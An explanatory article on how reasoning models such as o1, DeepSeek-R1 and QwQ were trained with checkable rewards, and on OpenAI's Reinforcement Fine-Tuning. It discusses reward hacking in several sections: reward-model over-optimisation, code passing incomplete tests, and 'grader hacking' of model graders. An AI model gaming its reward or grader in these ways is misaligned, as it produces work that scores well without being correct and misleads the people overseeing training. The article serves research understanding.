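# The turn to checkable rewards in late 2024: o1, DeepSeek-R1-Lite, QwQ and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning

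## Rewards from human preferences and rewards from checkable answers

OpenAI announced o1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* on 12 September 2024. Two Chinese developers followed in November, DeepSeek with DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview on the 20th and Alibaba's Qwen team with QwQ-32B-Preview. The software developer Simon Willison called the Qwen model "brand new" in *QwQ* on the 27th. OpenAI announced Reinforcement Fine-Tuning, a research programme in which customers could train its reasoning models on their own tasks, on 6 December, the date of the newsletter issue *SHIPMAS DAY 2*.

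These releases drew attention to where the reward comes from when developers train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Before late 2024, the usual scorer was a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. With the new models, developers seemed to be getting large gains from a simpler scorer, a program that checks whether the answer is right. But they disclosed little about their rewards, and much of what people believed about those rewards at the time was inference.

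### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Paying people to score every answer during training would cost too much, and people are inconsistent when they give numerical scores. The teaching text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids both problems by asking people only which of two answers is better and training a reward model to reproduce their choices.

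*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, set out the method that others copied. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. To fit it, OpenAI assumed that the gap between two scores fixes how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model:

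$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the contractor chose and $y_l$ the one the contractor rejected. Training minimises the average of $-\log P$ over all the pairs. If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, it gives the contractor's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point below, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the contractor's order. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a score of 2 means that the reward model ranks an answer above one that scores 1, but doesn't indicate whether the answer is correct.

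In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, answers about 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels at all. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves general text prediction, the algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. One purpose of the penalty, according to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), is to keep the policy's answers close to the samples on which the reward model trained.

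RLHF suited what OpenAI's customers were asking for. About 57% of their prompts called for open-ended generation or brainstorming, compared with about 18% for classification and question answering, and a prompt like "Write a story about a wise frog" has no answer key. But human preferences are an imprecise training target. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted the preferences of contractors whose judgments weren't in the training data about 70% of the time.

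### Why long optimisation against a reward model goes wrong

A reward model fitted to a finite set of comparisons will overrate some answers. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers, so it tends to find the overrated ones, and it finds more of them the harder it searches. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

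Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from the labels. The researchers then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

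$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty above). The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and past that point more training makes the model worse by the standard that matters. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better gold scores.

In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like stopping the training early. The policy drifted less, but its gold score was no higher at any given amount of drift. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

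Random error in the proxy explains only part of the pattern. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise of equal variance, about half of every gain in the proxy score is noise, but the true reward still rises. It falls only if something else happens, such as the policy shifting toward kinds of answers on which the proxy is badly wrong.

More preference data increases the achievable gain slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that this gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. If $K$ is not the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and increases the achievable gain by about 40%. Allowing more KL divergence than the data can support adds no gain and risks over-optimisation.

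In a DeepSeek training run of about 700 steps against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while the model's results on Codeforces programming problems got worse, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in its last stage of reinforcement learning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Having to keep this kind of training short is a serious restriction for anyone who hopes to improve reasoning by training for longer. OpenAI had reported in September 2024 that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning.

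### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks need no reward model. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the developer tells the model to put its final result in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program gives a score of 1 if the result matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the program compiles the model's code and runs it against tests. These scores are called verifiable rewards, and training on them became known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the name the Tülu 3 project used in November 2024.

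DeepSeek used both kinds of reward to train R1, and its inventory of the training data shows which tasks received each. The checkable tasks were 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 competition programming problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but not one in ordinary prose. A reward model for helpfulness scored creative writing, editing, role-playing and answers to general factual questions, and a separate reward model scored harmlessness.

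Outside mathematics and programming contests, a task can have a checkable reward if somebody can state in advance what a correct result looks like. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* gives examples such as code that compiles, passes its tests or fits an explicit schema.

DeepSeek said it avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. A fixed checker needs no retraining and has no learned errors to exploit. But it is still a proxy, since a guess at a four-option question earns full marks a quarter of the time, and faulty code can pass an incomplete set of tests. The programming sites from which DeepSeek took problems do not publish their tests, so the company had an earlier model write programs to generate new ones. The accuracy of the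 reward depends on how well DeepSeek then filtered these tests, discarding those that correct submissions failed and selecting those that caught faulty ones.

### Learned or checked, outcome or process

Discussions of o1 often conflated two questions, what produces the score and what the score applies to. A trained network or a fixed program can produce the score. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward applies to individual steps in the chain of thought, the text a model writes on its way to an answer. Either source of scores can be used with either type of reward.

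| | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned** | A reward model scores the whole answer, as in RLHF | A reward model scores each step of the reasoning |
| **Checked by a program** | The final answer matches the reference, or the code passes its tests | A program verifies each line of a calculation or each step of a formal proof |

An outcome reward can come from a learned model rather than a direct check of the answer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared two learned reward models on competition mathematics, one trained on feedback about final results and the other on feedback about each step. OpenAI generated many solutions to each problem and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring one. The process-trained model selected correct solutions more often, and its lead widened as the number of candidates grew. OpenAI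 also argued for process supervision on safety grounds.

Rewarding only the final answer can leave faulty reasoning uncorrected, as earlier work on grade-school word problems showed. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps, and needed less labelling. Among solutions that reached the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14% in the previous best results to 3.4%, but this required either feedback on steps or a learned reward model that emulated it.

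DeepSeek made both distinctions when it described R1, ruling out neural reward models for reasoning, "whether outcome-based or process-based". Its main reward was a checked outcome reward. It also added a score computed from the chain of thought alone, equal to the share of words in the target language.

### A worked example with GRPO

Whatever produces the rewards, an algorithm has to turn them into changes to the model. InstructGPT used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell whether an answer did better or worse than expected. This value network is typically about as large as the policy itself. DeepSeek introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from February of that year. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question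 and uses the group's own average as the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$, the number that decides how strongly to encourage or discourage it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If the model gives eight answers to a mathematics question and two are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. With an outcome reward, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage, including tokens in any mistaken steps before a correct result. The update makes the tokens of the two correct answers more likely and those of the other six less likely. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can usefully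 move a token's probability, and a KL penalty like the one in RLHF discourages drift from a reference model.

A correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer of the answers are correct. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage rises to about +2.65. If seven are correct, each gets only +0.38, and the one incorrect answer gets −2.65.

When all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage exactly zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO called DAPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Training on right-or-wrong rewards therefore depends on a supply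 of questions that the model solves only some of the time.

A learned reward model, by contrast, will usually give eight wrong answers eight slightly different scores, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those small differences up to the size of large ones. The model being trained gets a signal, but that signal may be mostly the reward model's noise.

Knowing that a developer used GRPO does not show whether its rewards were learned or whether they applied to steps, because the algorithm works with different kinds of reward. DeepSeek's experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, whose training data came from rule-based judgements of whether answers were correct. With 64 samples for each question, training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a process version, in which a reward model scores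 each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. This did better than the outcome version. DeepSeek later used GRPO to train R1, with rewards from checked answers.

Training a model on its own correct solutions predates o1. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeated the loop. The researchers described this as an approximation to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method discards wrong attempts, whereas GRPO would penalize them. Questions the model never solves contribute nothing to training, so the researchers showed the model the correct answers to those questions and asked it to reason backwards.

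## What OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen said about their models

The training methods STaR and GRPO were both public by September 2024, but OpenAI did not say whether it had trained o1 with anything like them. DeepSeek and Qwen disclosed even less about their models in November. In December, OpenAI did show a reward being used in training when it presented Reinforcement Fine-Tuning, but the customer supplies that reward.

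### o1

In its September post, OpenAI credited o1's abilities to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that trains the model's chain of thought and makes efficient use of data. It said this training teaches o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one isn't working. OpenAI did not say what the reward, algorithm or training problems were, or whether people, a learned model or a program judged the answers.

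When OpenAI explained why it hid the raw chain of thought from users, it said it could not train policy compliance or user preferences onto that text if it wanted to monitor it. The explanation does not specify what OpenAI rewarded in the final answers.

OpenAI disclosed more about computation. It published two plots of o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question exam for strong high-school mathematicians in the United States. In one, accuracy rises with the amount of reinforcement learning, and in the other it rises with the time the model spends on each answer. The computation axis is logarithmic in both, so each equal step along it multiplies the computation by the same factor. The training plot is weak evidence about whether OpenAI used a learned reward model. A policy trained against one tends to get worse after a while, and o1 had not, but OpenAI could have stopped training before any decline.

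GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems on average (an appendix to the same post gives 9.3%). o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised the figure to 83%. When OpenAI instead generated 1,000 attempts and ranked them with a "learned scoring function", o1 reached 93%, or 13.9 problems out of 15.

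So OpenAI was still using learned scorers in September 2024. But it used this one to choose among finished answers, and the 93% doesn't show whether OpenAI also used a similar scorer to train o1. Some of the gain over the majority vote may have come from sampling more attempts, since the scorer chose from about 16 times as many.

OpenAI combined learned and checked scores in programming too. It trained o1 further on programming and had the resulting model compete in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem. To choose submissions, OpenAI ran many candidate programs on the public test cases and on model-written tests, and also scored them with a learned function. The model got 213 points, in the 49th percentile. Choosing submissions at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the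 model got 362.14 points, above the gold medal threshold. The contest's own tests determined which of those submissions earned points, so the higher score suggests that the model was writing good programs that OpenAI's selection method failed to find.

OpenAI also had human trainers compare GPT-4o's anonymised answers to open-ended prompts with those of o1-preview, the early version of o1 that it released that day. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks. One would expect this result if OpenAI had trained the model mostly on answers that a program can check, but also if a long chain of thought helps less with writing than with mathematics.

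### DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview

In a very short announcement on 20 November, DeepSeek claimed that its model performed at the level of o1-preview on AIME and on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and promised open models and API access "soon". Users could watch the model's reasoning as it appeared, which OpenAI did not allow with o1. A plot showed the model's AIME score rising as its reasoning got longer.

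DeepSeek's announcement contains nothing about training or rewards. Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model* (2024) noted that DeepSeek had provided no model card and no detailed account of how it trained the model. DeepSeek had not published a paper. It had not released the weights either, so outsiders could only use the model on DeepSeek's chat site, which allowed 50 messages a day.

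According to DeepSeek's benchmark figures, reported in the DeepLearning.AI article *Reasoning Revealed*, the new model scored higher than o1-preview on AIME (52.5% against 44.6%) and MATH (91.6% against 85.5%). The two were close on Codeforces (1,450 against 1,428). DeepSeek's model scored lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

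One early user reported a similar pattern in the LessWrong discussion of *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*. In an informal test, the model matched o1-preview on high-school competition mathematics but was noticeably worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. The mathematics result makes it less likely that DeepSeek had merely tuned the model to the mathematics benchmarks. The discussion also includes a description of the visible reasoning as clear English with an occasional Chinese character.

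DeepSeek-R1-Lite's readable reasoning helped people study how the model reached its answers, but it did not show how DeepSeek had scored those answers in training. The company explained that only when it released the full R1 model in 2025.

### QwQ-32B-Preview

Qwen introduced its model in a flowery post, *QwQ: Reflect Deeply on the Boundaries of the Unknown*, which compares the model to a student of philosophy. Unlike OpenAI and DeepSeek, Qwen released the weights immediately. The accompanying model card, *QwQ-32B-Preview*, lists 32.5 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. Willison ran the model at home from a 20-gigabyte download.

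Qwen released QwQ's weights but not its training recipe. Neither the model card nor Qwen's post names a reward or an algorithm. On training, the card has only the words "Pretraining & Post-training", and the post attributes the model's skill to "deep exploration and countless trials".

In the closing paragraph of the post, Qwen listed process reward models among its research directions, along with critique by language models, multi-step reasoning and "reinforcement learning with system feedback". It did not say that it had used any of these for QwQ, so the list doesn't show whether the model learned from process rewards, from checked answers, or from both.

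Qwen was more open about its model's faults. It said the model could switch languages unexpectedly or reason in circles without reaching an answer, and that it was weaker at common-sense reasoning than at mathematics and code. When Willison asked the model for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, it answered in Chinese.

One of Qwen's examples shows a mild case of the circling. The task is to add one pair of parentheses to 1 + 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9 so that it equals 479. The model tries one placement three times, getting 275 each time, and sometimes adds two pairs, which the task forbids. It eventually finds 1 + 2 × (3 + 4 × 5 + 6) × 7 + 8 × 9, checks the arithmetic again and stops. A program could score the final line of this transcript instantly, and the transcript would get full marks under an outcome reward despite the repeated and invalid attempts.

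The published scores put QwQ close to DeepSeek's preview and well below the full o1 on AIME:

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 60.3% | 50.6% | OpenAI |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% | OpenAI |
| o1 | 74.4% | 94.8% | 77.3% | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 52.5% | 91.6% | below o1-preview | *Reasoning Revealed* |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | 90.6% | 65.2% | Qwen |

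These figures are only roughly comparable because each company ran its own tests. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion noticed that DeepSeek listed GPT-4o at 76.6% on MATH, while OpenAI's o1 post listed it at 60.3%. DeepSeek's figure seems to come from OpenAI's original GPT-4o announcement. The gap between these two scores for nominally the same model is more than twice the gap between DeepSeek's model and o1-preview. OpenAI and DeepSeek also gave different Codeforces ratings for o1-preview, which OpenAI's post put at 1,258.

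### Reinforcement Fine-Tuning

On 6 December, OpenAI announced Reinforcement Fine-Tuning, in which customers supply problems with known answers and a grader, a function that scores each of the model's answers from 0 to 1. Customers could already fine-tune some OpenAI models by supplying example answers for the model to imitate, which works well for changing tone or format. OpenAI recommended Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for tasks whose answers are easy to grade against a "correct" one, in fields such as law, healthcare and finance.

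OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes the training as a loop. The platform takes a problem from the training set and samples several answers from the model. The grader scores each answer, and a policy-gradient update changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The platform then moves on to the next problem, and usually goes through the whole set more than once. It also periodically runs the grader on a separate validation set, so the customer can see whether the model is improving on problems it has not trained on.

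In OpenAI's launch video, *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, staff explained that the grader scores the final answer and that training then reinforces the lines of thinking that led to correct answers. This is an outcome reward. The staff also said that a few dozen examples could be enough.

The presenters also said that OpenAI used the same technique internally to train GPT-4o and the o1 models. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* quotes John Allard, an engineer on the fine-tuning team, saying something similar about o1's algorithms and infrastructure. These statements are the closest OpenAI came in 2024 to describing how it trained o1. But as with GRPO, one can't tell the reward from the algorithm, and GPT-4o is not a reasoning model.

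### The rare-disease demonstration

OpenAI demonstrated reinforcement fine-tuning by training a model to name the gene whose mutation caused a patient's disease, given the patient's symptoms. A computational biologist at Berkeley Lab had assembled the data from hundreds of published case reports, working with the Charité hospital in Germany and the Monarch Initiative. The training set had about 1,100 cases. Each included a description of the patient, the symptoms present, the symptoms doctors had ruled out, and the gene responsible, which was hidden from the model.

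The model had to return a list of candidate genes, with the most likely first, and an explanation. The grader that OpenAI showed scored the list by the position of the correct gene and did not score the explanation. A correct gene in first place scored 1, one in second place scored about 0.7, and the score fell towards 0 further down the list.

Partial credit changes what the model can learn from a case. Suppose the correct gene is FOXE3, as in OpenAI's example, and the model produces four lists. One ranks FOXE3 first, one ranks it second, and two leave it out. The scores are 1, 0.7, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.425. OpenAI has not said whether its platform compares each answer with the group's average, as GRPO does, but if it does, both lists that contain FOXE3 become more likely. A grader that gave credit only for first place would return 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the training would discourage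 the near miss as strongly as the two lists without the gene. If no list ranked FOXE3 first, that grader would return four zeros and the model would learn nothing from the case, whereas with partial credit it could still learn from a near miss.

OpenAI tuned o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of o1, and tested it on about 200 cases. None of the correct genes in the validation data appeared in the training data, so the model could not score well by memorising which symptoms go with which gene. The untuned o1-mini put the correct gene first in 17.7% of cases, the full o1 in 25%, and the tuned o1-mini in 31%.

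The tuned model scored about 13 percentage points higher than the untuned model. That is roughly three standard errors for samples of this size, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The lead over o1, which OpenAI presented as the main result of the demonstration, is much less certain because six points on 200 cases is only about 12 patients, or 1.3 standard errors assuming the two results are independent.

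Even after tuning, the model usually failed to find the gene. The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains* reported that the correct gene appeared somewhere in the model's list in up to 45% of cases. The Berkeley biologist called the performance impressive but said there was no fair comparison with existing software, which normally also uses the patient's genetic sequence. He expected the best near-term solution to combine the model with such software.

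### What a grader can check

In the December demonstration the grader compared an answer with a known gene. The finished product had a wider range, which OpenAI's *Graders* sets out:

| Grader | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|
| String check | 1 if the output matches the reference text, otherwise 0 |
| Text similarity | A standard measure of how closely the output resembles the reference |
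| Model | Another language model, following the customer's written instructions |
| Python | The customer's own code |
| Combined | A formula applied to the scores of several graders |

String checks and most Python graders give verifiable rewards, but a model grader doesn't, because its score is a neural network's judgement, even when the network is given a reference answer. Unlike an RLHF reward model, a model grader isn't trained on human comparisons for this purpose, and the customer only writes a prompt. But the model in training can exploit the grader's mistakes, as it can with a reward model.

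OpenAI's worked example combines a string check with grading by a model. A model answers questions about a company's security policy with a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. The string check scores the label, GPT-4o scores the explanation, and each contributes half of the reward. An answer with the wrong label can therefore earn up to 0.5 if GPT-4o scores its explanation highly, as much as an answer with the right label and an explanation that scores zero.

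OpenAI warned customers about this kind of failure, which it called grader hacking, and advised them to compare the grader's scores with those of human experts. A model that has learned to exploit the grader will get high scores from the grader and low ones from the experts. OpenAI also preferred scores that rise gradually with quality to a plain pass or fail. Gradual scores give the model more to learn from, as in the gene task, but a customer who uses a model grader to produce them loses some of the protection against grader hacking that a fixed check provides.

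OpenAI told customers to choose tasks for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning that the model already gets right occasionally. Experts working independently should agree on the answer, and a guess should rarely be correct. The grader must also work without human involvement.

OpenAI's platform also limited how answers could be graded. A Python grader could run for at most two minutes, with two gigabytes of memory and no network access. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning updates*, a customer asked to connect a scoring model running on his own servers, and OpenAI staff replied that the platform did not yet support outside graders. The platform therefore could not handle tasks whose answers depended on a long simulation or a laboratory test, even when those answers were checkable.

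### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI had planned to launch Reinforcement Fine-Tuning publicly in early 2025, and its *Changelog* dates the launch to 7 May 2025. By then the model on offer was o4-mini, a later small reasoning model, and customers had to verify their organisation to use it. In the forum announcement, OpenAI reported that Accordance, a company in the trial programme, had improved performance on tax and accounting tasks by 40%, but OpenAI did not explain there how Accordance measured this.

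In its AgentKit announcement of October 2025, OpenAI said that reinforcement fine-tuning was also in private beta for GPT-5. But the customer guide still listed o4-mini as the only choice on 7 May 2026, when OpenAI began to close its whole fine-tuning platform, exactly a year after the launch. That day, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. From 2 July it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

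OpenAI said that fine-tuned models would keep working until it retired the models they were based on. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, its fine-tuned versions and o1.

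## How outsiders thought o1 was trained, and what later papers showed

OpenAI had said it trained o1's chain of thought with reinforcement learning, but had not said what it rewarded. Outsiders tried to work out the rest from the wording of the September post, its sample transcripts and earlier research. Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter of Cornell University set out the main possibilities in a talk, *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling* (2024). Their listed sources were discussions with experts, published papers and rumours on social media. A lecturer whose course is on MIT OpenCourseWare drew on the talk and told students that the account of o1 was a "best guess".

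### Four hypotheses

Rush and Ritter began with OpenAI's one-sentence description of o1's training. They took "reinforcement learning" to mean that the training signal came from problems with verifiable answers, "chain of thought" to mean that o1 does its extra thinking in a single stream of text, and "data-efficient" to mean that OpenAI used a limited set of problems. The inference about verifiable answers was the weakest, since reinforcement learning also works with learned scores, and they noted that OpenAI had mainly been interested in learned verifiers.

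They put the training problem in one formula. Given a problem $x$, the model writes a chain of reasoning $z$ and then an answer, and a verifier checks the answer. Training should make a correct answer as likely as possible, averaged over all the chains the model might write:

$$\max_\theta \sum_x \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\big[\,p_\theta(\text{correct} \mid x, z)\,\big]$$

Nobody can compute this average because there are too many possible chains. The four hypotheses describe different ways of finding good chains to learn from.

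In guess and check, the developer samples many chains, keeps the ones that end in a right answer and fine-tunes the model on them, as in STaR. This is simple, scales easily and had worked in published experiments. But it wastes a lot of computation on hard problems, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has to write about a thousand chains to get one it can learn from. Rush and Ritter also saw no evidence that the method teaches a model to plan or to correct itself, and OpenAI had said that o1 learned to correct its mistakes.

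Process rewards score each step to guide the model while it is still writing. One way to score a step is to stop the chain there, let the model finish it several times and count the right answers. If six of eight completions succeed from one point and only two of eight succeed after the next step, that step was probably a mistake. These repeated completions take a lot of compute, so the developer trains a network to predict the success rate. The network can be a language model that writes out its judgement, so a single model might both reason and judge. This idea fits a transcript in OpenAI's post, in which o1 considers one option in a multiple-choice question and then writes, "Is that a good explanation? Hmm." Step-by-step guides had worked well in earlier research, but Rush and Ritter weren't sure that they would be enough to produce planning.

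AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned by searching through possible moves and training on the results of its own games. For a language model, each reasoning step would be a move. The developer would run a tree search during training, check the answers at the ends of the branches, and train both the model and its guide on the results. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program explores the step with the highest value of

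$$\frac{w}{N} + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of times it has tried the step, $w$ is the number of those tries that succeeded, $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of times it has visited the point before the step, and $\alpha$ sets how much it explores. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the program has visited that point ten times. A step with four successes in eight tries scores 1.04. A step with no successes in two tries scores 1.07, so the program tries the unsuccessful step again because it knows so little about it.

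Search of this kind had produced some of the most famous results in reinforcement learning, and it might explain why o1's transcripts backtrack. But it is complicated and requires the developer to keep many unfinished chains open at once. Rush and Ritter also saw OpenAI's comments as evidence against it. Deciphr AI's *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling (o1)*, a set of machine-generated notes on the talk, quotes Rush as saying that OpenAI's release material contained nothing about tree search in training.

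Learning to correct starts with a failed chain of thought. The developer searches for a continuation that fixes the mistake and trains the model on the whole text, including the mistake. In one variant, the developer writes out an entire tree search as one long text, including the dead ends. This would explain o1's corrections and would produce a single model. However, the model may learn to skip the bad attempt and write the good one directly, and the mistakes in the examples may not resemble the ones it makes itself. The O1 Replication Journey, a project led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tried a version of this idea in October 2024. Its method, "journey learning", trained a model on full solution paths, including wrong turns and recoveries.

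In the slides, Rush gives points for and against each hypothesis and chooses none, although some readers thought he favoured process rewards. Deciphr AI's notes don't record such a preference either. They quote Rush as saying that "a lot of experts I talked to were convinced" that something like learning to correct was behind o1, but he was reporting other people's opinions.

### Nathan Lambert changes his mind

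Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models at the research institute Ai2 and writes the newsletter Interconnects, at first took OpenAI's public statements about o1 at face value. He guessed that OpenAI rewarded each reasoning step during training, and that o1 ran a shallow search while answering, with a verifier scoring each possible next step. In his early December 2024 post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he concluded that one could explain o1 without either step-by-step rewards or search.

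The main evidence that o1 used search was OpenAI's plot of its accuracy against test-time compute. The plot seems to imply that OpenAI could set how long o1 thinks, which is easy with search because one can search more widely. Lambert pointed out that OpenAI could have made the plot without this control, by sampling many answers to every problem, sorting them by length and averaging the accuracy within each range of lengths. This only works if every range contains a similar mix of problems, since harder problems tend to get longer answers. DeepSeek's R1, for example, later used fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. The method is still feasible, so the plot is weak evidence of search.

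Lambert now thought that OpenAI had trained o1 on a very large set of prompts with verifiable answers, such as mathematics problems, code with unit tests and instructions with checkable constraints. A varied training set, strong regularisation or both would have let OpenAI train the model for a long time without making it worse.

Lambert still supposed that OpenAI supplemented outcome rewards by using language models extensively to find where a chain of thought had gone wrong and write a better next step, perhaps only when the final answer was wrong. He admitted that this was "in spirit very close to process rewards". In Rush and Ritter's terms, he had moved from process rewards and search to a mixture of "guess and check" and "learning to correct".

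Some of his evidence came from Tülu 3, the Ai2 project that gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards its name. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Interconnects describes runs with hundreds of thousands of training episodes on datasets of only a few thousand prompts. When the team let the training run well past the point where it was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain of thought. This partly answers Rush and Ritter's objection that simple methods had not been shown to teach correction. It is much weaker evidence about how to reach o1's scores, because the Tülu team was trying to gain "the last few percentage points" from a model already trained on related examples.

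Lambert took Reinforcement Fine-Tuning as another sign of how o1 was trained. He called Tülu 3's method "extremely similar" to Reinforcement Fine-Tuning, and wrote that the best speculation was that OpenAI had trained o1 mostly on data with verifiable outputs, "much like this API". He also took the product as a sign that OpenAI had made reinforcement learning stable. A year earlier he had heard of laboratories launching several runs at once and keeping the ones that didn't crash, which would not be acceptable in a service for customers. His argument about stability is stronger than his argument about rewards, because a fine-tuning service has to use rewards that customers can supply, whatever OpenAI uses for its own models.

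### DeepSeek's account of R1

DeepSeek published its R1 paper in January 2025, a version in *Nature* in September and a revision in January 2026. The most informative experiment for testing the guesses is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without first showing it example solutions. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward was the sum of two equally weighted rule-based scores, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags, and neither depended on the quality of the reasoning.

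Training took 10,400 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% with majority voting. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* had reported 71.0% for a single attempt. o1 had scored 74.4%, or 83.3% with majority voting.

So a developer could match o1 on this exam by rewarding a model for correct answers and for following a format. But R1-Zero was worse than o1 at programming in DeepSeek's original comparison, with a Codeforces rating of 1,444 to o1's 1,843 and a LiveCodeBench score of 50.0% to o1's 63.4%.

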